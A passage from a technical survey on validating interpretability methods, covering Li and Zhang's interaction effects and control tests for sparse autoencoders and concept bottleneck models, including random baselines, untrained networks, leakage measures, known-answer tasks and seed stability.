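I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The second line is what remains of the joint score after subtracting the separate contributions. Li and Zhang's example is "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose a network's score for "beginner" is 1 with both words masked, 2 with only "green" visible, 1 with only "hand" visible, and 6 with both visible.

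| Set | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | 1 | 1 |
| "green" | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| "hand" | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| "green" and "hand" | 6 − 2 − 1 + 1 | 4 |

The four effects add up to 6, the score for the full expression. Masking "hand" leaves only the first two effects, which add up to 2, the score for the masked expression.

This works for any number of variables. The score for a set M of visible variables is the sum of I(S) over every S inside M. In that sum, each v(T) appears once for every S that contains T and lies inside M, with alternating signs. If M has m more variables than T, the signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵐ, which is 0 unless m = 0, so every term cancels except v(M).

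Interactions can also be negative. In the earlier example of a zebra score that is 1 if stripes, a mane, or both are present, each feature alone has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1, which corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Describing this classifier takes three "and" interactions but only one "or" interaction. Li and Zhang therefore also allow "or" interactions, which shortens the list of symbols.

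### How few interactions are enough

A set of n variables has 2ⁿ subsets, so a list of every interaction would be too long to explain anything to a reader. Li and Zhang counted an interaction as salient if its strength was more than 5% of that of the strongest interaction for the same input. They found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes.

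How sparse this is depends on n. The shapes had 8 to 10 labelled parts. With 8 parts there are 256 possible interactions, so 80 would be nearly a third of them. With 10 parts there are 1,024, so 20 would be about 2%. Each shape consists of 2,500 points, but calculating all the interactions between that many variables is impossible. Someone has to group the points into parts first, and the grouping determines which symbols the method can find.

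The 5% cut-off also doesn't limit the total error from ignoring weaker interactions. If 900 ignored interactions all had the same sign and were each 1% as strong as the strongest interaction, they would add up to nine times its strength. An analyst should therefore compare the sum of the salient interactions with the network's score, on masked inputs as well as the original.

Li and Zhang then tested whether the interactions carry over from one case to another:

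- **Between inputs:** a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones across inputs of the same class. This test used a stricter cut-off of 10%.
- **Between networks:** 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network trained on the same task. The share was higher for stronger interactions. For random sets of interactions it was usually below 5%.
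- **Discrimination:** when an interaction was salient for several inputs of a class, it usually pushed their scores in the same direction. The average share in the more common direction was usually above 80%.

The last figure should be compared with a baseline, because the share in the more common direction can't be below 50%. For an interaction that is salient in only three inputs, random directions would average 75%. Li and Zhang reduce this problem by giving more weight to interactions that are salient more often.

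### Is it only arithmetic?

Li and Zhang ask whether interactions are concepts in the network or just a mathematical transformation of its output. Interactions reproduce the scores exactly in either case, because the cancellation works for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers. So only sparsity, transfer and discrimination can count as evidence that interactions are concepts.

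Three of their experiments show that these properties aren't automatic. Giving some training examples random labels or adding noise to the inputs made the interactions transfer less well between inputs and point less consistently in one direction. When colour alone was enough to separate birds from backgrounds, interactions between several image regions became much weaker. In all three cases, the effects still added up to the network's score, but the patterns changed with what the network could learn.

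Sparsity also depends on the masking value, so two analysts could report very different numbers of symbols (interactions) for the same function and input. Suppose a score is the product of ten inputs, each equal to 2. If masking sets an input to 0, the score is 0 unless all ten are visible, so there is a single interaction, with an effect of 1,024. If masking sets an input to 1, there are 1,024 interactions, each with an effect of 1.

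Li and Zhang masked input variables by replacing them with zero for handwritten digits, the average value for tabular data and other images, and the centre of the shape for three-dimensional points. These choices are reasonable, but none is neutral, for the same reasons as in deletion tests. Repeating the count with several masking values would show how much of the sparsity comes from the network rather than the masking. The transfer results need the same check, because every comparison between inputs or networks used the same kind of masking on both sides.

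Transfer between networks doesn't show that they work the same way, because the interactions are calculated entirely from outputs on masked inputs. Two networks with the same outputs on those inputs must have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. Small differences in output can also produce large differences in the interactions, so interactions between many variables are the least trustworthy. The effect of a set of ten variables combines 1,024 masked scores, and if each score is off by up to 0.01, the effect can be off by up to 10.24.

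Li and Zhang say that a 2023 paper by Ren and others proved mathematically that sparse interactions emerge in neural networks. But they find no theoretical guarantee that an interaction represents a concept the network has learned, and conclude that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. Still, interactions meet a stricter standard than most of the rule sets above. A complete list of interactions gives the network's exact score for every combination of masked variables, whereas a rule set with 87% agreement matches only the network's chosen class, and only on most inputs.

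## Tests with random symbols, untrained networks and known answers

A rule set that agrees with a network on 87% of inputs may be a good explanation, or any rule set of that size may do as well. A control helps to distinguish these cases by repeating the test after a change that should affect the score in a predictable way if the score is sound.

| Control | What changes | Sound result | What it rules out |
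|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | random symbols replace the learned ones | the score falls | a score that any symbols would get |
| Untrained network | random weights replace the trained ones | evidence of learned concepts disappears | concepts that come from the inputs or the architecture |
| Leakage test | yes-or-no values replace exact scores | accuracy hardly changes | class information hidden in the exact scores |
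| Known answer | a network or dataset with known concepts replaces the real one | the method finds those concepts | a method that fails even in an easy case |
| New seeds | the random starting values | scores and symbols stay similar | a lucky run |

### Random symbols

If random symbols score about as well as the learned ones, the score is no evidence for the learned ones. Kumar and Ahuja found this problem in the kind of learned map that Yeh and colleagues use for the completeness score. With random directions as concepts, the map still agreed with the classifier on 97.6% of images. Random concepts can also give high accuracy in concept bottleneck models if each class can use many of them.

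The random symbols should match the learned ones in number, in length and in how many are active per input, and the surrogate should get the same training with both. Otherwise a difference in any of these could explain the gap in scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a partly random version of this control. An autoencoder's encoder weights determine when each feature is active, and its decoder weights give the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

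- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random while the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from 2024, with 160 active features. "Probing" is the accuracy of predicting a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from a single feature, where guessing gives 0.50. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others. For example, copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there should remain French.

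| Autoencoder | Variance reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers conclude that the restricted versions match full training, but they choose the best restricted version separately for each measure, and no single version matches on all three. Results also vary by version on a fourth measure, how well a language model can describe the features. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training, but only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7.

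The soft-frozen directions can also turn a long way from their random starting points towards learned concepts. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This doesn't fully explain the result, since the editing score was still 0.68 with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a concept.

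Across three layers of two language models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reproduced variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds per version, so the test could easily have missed real differences. In two of the three layers, most editing scores were close to 0.5 even with full training, so no version could do much worse.

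Learned features have a clearer advantage on some other tasks. One is naming the recipient in sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment on this task in which autoencoders with a frozen decoder were much worse than trained ones at controlling the answer through a few features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a similar advantage in matching terms that mean the same thing. The control replaced the whole encoder with a random one that had the same number of features (131,072) and nearly the same average number active. On biomedical terms, the learned features led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score from 0 to 1, and the random ones did worse than the original activations. The match in sparsity was imperfect, since half of the inputs activated 50 or fewer random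 features, and 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

A random control on one task therefore doesn't validate results on another. An autoencoder may have learned useful features even if they score about the same as random ones on a particular measure.

### Untrained and reshuffled networks

The next control keeps the explanation method and randomises the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for heat maps of important pixels. The researchers randomised a trained network's weights, either in all its layers or in one layer at a time, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't show what the network learned, because training changes only the weights.

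Their second test trains a network on shuffled labels. If shuffling spreads the "zebra" labels over pictures of cabs and cucumbers, an explanation shouldn't link stripes to the zebra class. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly depended on the network's weights or training data.

The shuffling test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each image all the concept labels of another image, so realistic combinations such as stripes and hooves stay together but no longer describe the image they are assigned to.

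Whether a method passes such a test can depend on the images, so a failure on one dataset may not be due to the method alone. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate network to recognise each object. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

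For symbolic explanations, as with FAX, high agreement with an untrained network isn't a fault in itself, but any evidence that the network has learned concepts should disappear.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models from 2023, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

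- the trained model;
- the model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without its original word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input);
- the model as it was before training;
- a control in which the trained model received new random noise in place of each word's embedding.

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and then used the descriptions to predict which words in a text activated them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

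An autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" even in an untrained network. The network turns the word into similar activations each time, so the autoencoder can find a direction for it. The description "the word Tuesday" will then predict the feature almost perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of activity on word i). A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of about 1.39. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but not in the random ones, as expected if only the trained models built up more abstract features. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control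 had high entropy too. A feature that scores well on both measures is better evidence of an abstract concept than one that scores well on only one.

On other measures, the random network can even score higher. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test that deletes the features linked to one class and checks that the other classes are unaffected. A random transformer scored higher than the trained one, but each model is scored relative to its own starting accuracy, which was much lower for the random model.

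The control does sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work that used autoencoders and found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because many of its concepts are already rare and distinct in the input. An image classifier could resemble either case, so an analyst should run the control on the network being explained.

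### How a score for "striped" can reveal the class

Leakage can make a set of correctly named concepts look more informative than it is. Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell zebras from tigers using a single concept, "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept shouldn't help. But the model gives every tiger a score of 0.71 and every zebra a score of 0.74, and its last layer computes

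zebra score = 100 × (striped − 0.725)

This is −1.5 for tigers and 1.5 for zebras, so the model is always right. A reader who sees both scores rounded to 0.7 could not tell how the model distinguishes tigers from zebras.

If a person corrects a tiger's stripes score from 0.71 to 1, because the tiger is plainly striped, the zebra score rises to 27.5 and the model misclassifies the tiger as a zebra.

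A threshold of 0.5 turns both scores into "yes" and removes the hidden information. If zebras and tigers are equally common, accuracy then falls to 50%. But the threshold has to come from the meaning of the concept. An analyst who instead maximized accuracy would choose a threshold between 0.71 and 0.74, and the thresholded symbol would reveal the class as well as the original scores did.

### Measuring leakage

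Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let ĉᵢ be the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ its true value, y the class and H(y) the uncertainty about the class. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of the concept is

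CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

In the example, the true value of "striped" is always "yes", so it contains no information about the class, but the predicted score is enough to determine the class exactly. CTL is therefore 1. Thresholding the score at 0.5 reduces CTL to 0. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information the predicted concepts contain about one another with how much the true concepts do.

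Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on an artificial task, and both were about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the class. They then gave each model's last layer the true concept values. One was as accurate as a layer trained on those values, but the other was 30 percentage points worse. The second model was also leakier as measured by CTL. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

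*CBM-Bench* has since adopted CTL. Other measures compare classifiers trained on the predicted concepts with classifiers trained on the true ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* makes this comparison for growing sets of concepts, starting with those least related to the class, where leakage is easiest to see. Its example is a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to recognise men. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier used to calculate it.

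A low CTL doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from a single seed. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

CTL also misses information that enters through the concept labels. In CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs, people marked the attributes in each picture, but most researchers use a version that gives every photograph of a species the same attributes. A model can then recognise the species and infer all the attributes correctly from it. Its CTL is 0 because its predictions match the labels, although it may have predicted a curved beak without using the part of the image that shows the beak.

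*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares the two kinds of label. The researchers tested a standard bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which shows the user a score for each concept and passes a vector for that concept to its last layer. They trained simple classifiers to predict the species from the scores alone. The table gives the accuracy of each prediction.

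| Labels | Model | Own prediction | From exact scores | From thresholded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per photograph | concept embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Per photograph | standard | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per species | concept embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Per species | standard | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

With labels for each photograph, thresholding the concept scores into yes-or-no values lowered the concept embedding model's accuracy by 13 points, which is a sign of leakage through the exact scores. With labels for each species, thresholding barely changed accuracy because the pattern of yes-or-no values still identified the species. A classifier given the human annotations for each photograph reached only 37.5% accuracy. Those annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but it makes accuracies around 70% hard to attribute to the named attributes alone.

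The audit found that much of the extra information came from letting each concept score draw on a large area of the picture. The researchers used the species labels to train networks whose features covered either the whole bird or only small patches. Predictions from the exact scores were 72% accurate with whole-bird features, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. The smallest patches also made the concept predictions less accurate, so some of the drop to 16% came from failing to detect the attributes.

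Even with small patches, the model trained on species labels often used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. Its strongest response to a body attribute was near the correct part 18% of the time, compared with 46% for a model trained on labels for each photograph.

Blurring parts of the picture also showed that the concept embedding model's concept scores can miss the reason for a change in its prediction. When the researchers blurred the part that an attribute describes, the attribute's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than after blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of these cases.

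Removing all leakage may not be the right goal for a new model, since a model limited to a vocabulary that lacks important concepts can't be accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models with extra channels that bypass their concepts can lose a lot of accuracy when those channels are removed. But an explanation that leaves out the information in those channels isn't faithful to the model.

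### Data and networks with known concepts

Nobody has the true explanation of an ordinary classifier, but researchers can build a task for which they know it. For example, Yeh and colleagues made artificial images in which each of 15 shapes was present half the time, independently of the others. Only five of the shapes determined the images' 15 yes-or-no labels. One label was "yes" if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

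Yeh and colleagues asked people to name the shapes and also used an automatic measure. They measured how accurately a threshold on a concept's score predicted whether a shape was present, matched each shape to its best concept and averaged the accuracies. Always guessing "present" would give about 0.50.

| Method | Automatic alignment |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 0.98 |
| PCA | 0.88 |
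| k-means | 0.86 |
| ACE | 0.74 |

The known answer also showed that the other methods failed by finding the same shape twice, merging two shapes into one concept or picking out a shape that didn't affect any label. ACE had a particular disadvantage because it chose its concepts by TCAV score. Adding shape 2 raises the score for the example label when shape 3 is absent and lowers it when shape 3 is present, so shape 2 can look unimportant on average.

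This dataset determines which shapes matter but not how the network represents them. A late layer might contain a direction for "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3" and none for either shape alone. A method that found this direction would lose points even though it described the layer correctly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by generating the activations directly. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The autoencoders had the right number of features and the right average number active. A direction counted as found if a feature matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%.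 TopK keeps the same number of features active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average.

When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, all four designs reproduced 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Better reconstruction does not ensure that an autoencoder finds the true features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some features tended to occur together. Every autoencoder reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. The typical true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest match, and about ten times too many features were active. In a real network, nobody would know that this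 number was too high, because the correct number is unknown.

A stricter test specifies the network's computation as well as its data. A programmer can write a small program directly into a network's weights, or train a network until swapping its internal values has the same effects as swapping the corresponding values in the program. The analyst then knows every intermediate step and can check whether an explanation includes it.

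### Do such networks resemble ordinary ones?

Networks built from programs are usually easier to explain than ordinary ones. Someone who writes the weights by hand can give each variable its own direction, whereas an ordinary network may spread a variable over many neurons and mix it with others. Training a network to follow a program gives less tidy weights, but still pushes each variable towards a chosen place in the network. A network trained this way would be a poor test of interchange interventions, because it was trained to pass them.

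Artificial activations have similar limits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the true features occurred independently, unlike stripes and manes. TopK's result on these activations was nearly perfect, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one. The researchers suggest that TopK's success depended on the simplified data. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the frozen versions' scores whether the trained TopK found the real model's features.

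Tests with known answers are therefore more useful for rejecting a method or measure than for approving one. A method that misses a concept in a simple network is unlikely to do better in a complicated one. Success shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold, so the artificial data should include whatever makes real networks difficult to explain, such as rare concepts and concepts that occur together.

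### Refitting with new seeds

The last control is to refit the explanation with different random starting values. The scores and the symbols need separate checks because one can be stable when the other isn't.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests 15 autoencoders by using a direction from each to change the network's behaviour and measuring how much of the intended effect it recovers. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points. All 15 directions did better than a random direction of the same length, which recovered 13.4%, but 13 did worse than a direction found by subtracting one group's average activation from another's. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could therefore have found it either better or worse than this simple method.

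An analyst can compare the symbols from two runs by pairing each symbol in the first with one in the second, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity. The similarity of each pair also matters, because even the best available match may point in quite a different direction.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of autoencoders trained on different amounts of text. On Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features from a run with 5 million tokens closely matched those from a run with 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Yet the smaller runs reproduced the model's predictions nearly as well as the largest one, so an explanation's score can stay stable while most of its symbols change. Results were broadly similar for the other two models in the study, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

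Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the seed, and they summarise three studies of repeatability. The first found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. The second found that the features as a group still cover similar spaces. The third found that the features that change contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall within small groups of directions that recur.

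Two runs can find different features that cover the same space. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If scores can be negative, either pair can rebuild any activation in the plane. But even the best one-to-one match between the runs has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, and a person naming the four directions might well give each a different name.

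We can't always tell which pair is right by collecting more data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs converge on the same features as the data grow, but only if training finds a best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition can fail, as in Squires and Ravikumar's example of two accounts that fit the same activations equally well.

A report on an explanation should give the average and spread of its scores over several random seeds, and the share of symbols that recur across runs. If a symbol appears in only one run, the analyst can remove it and measure how much the classifier's output changes. A large change would mean that the symbol captures something the classifier uses, even if other runs divide it up differently. There is little reason to keep a symbol that neither recurs nor affects the output.
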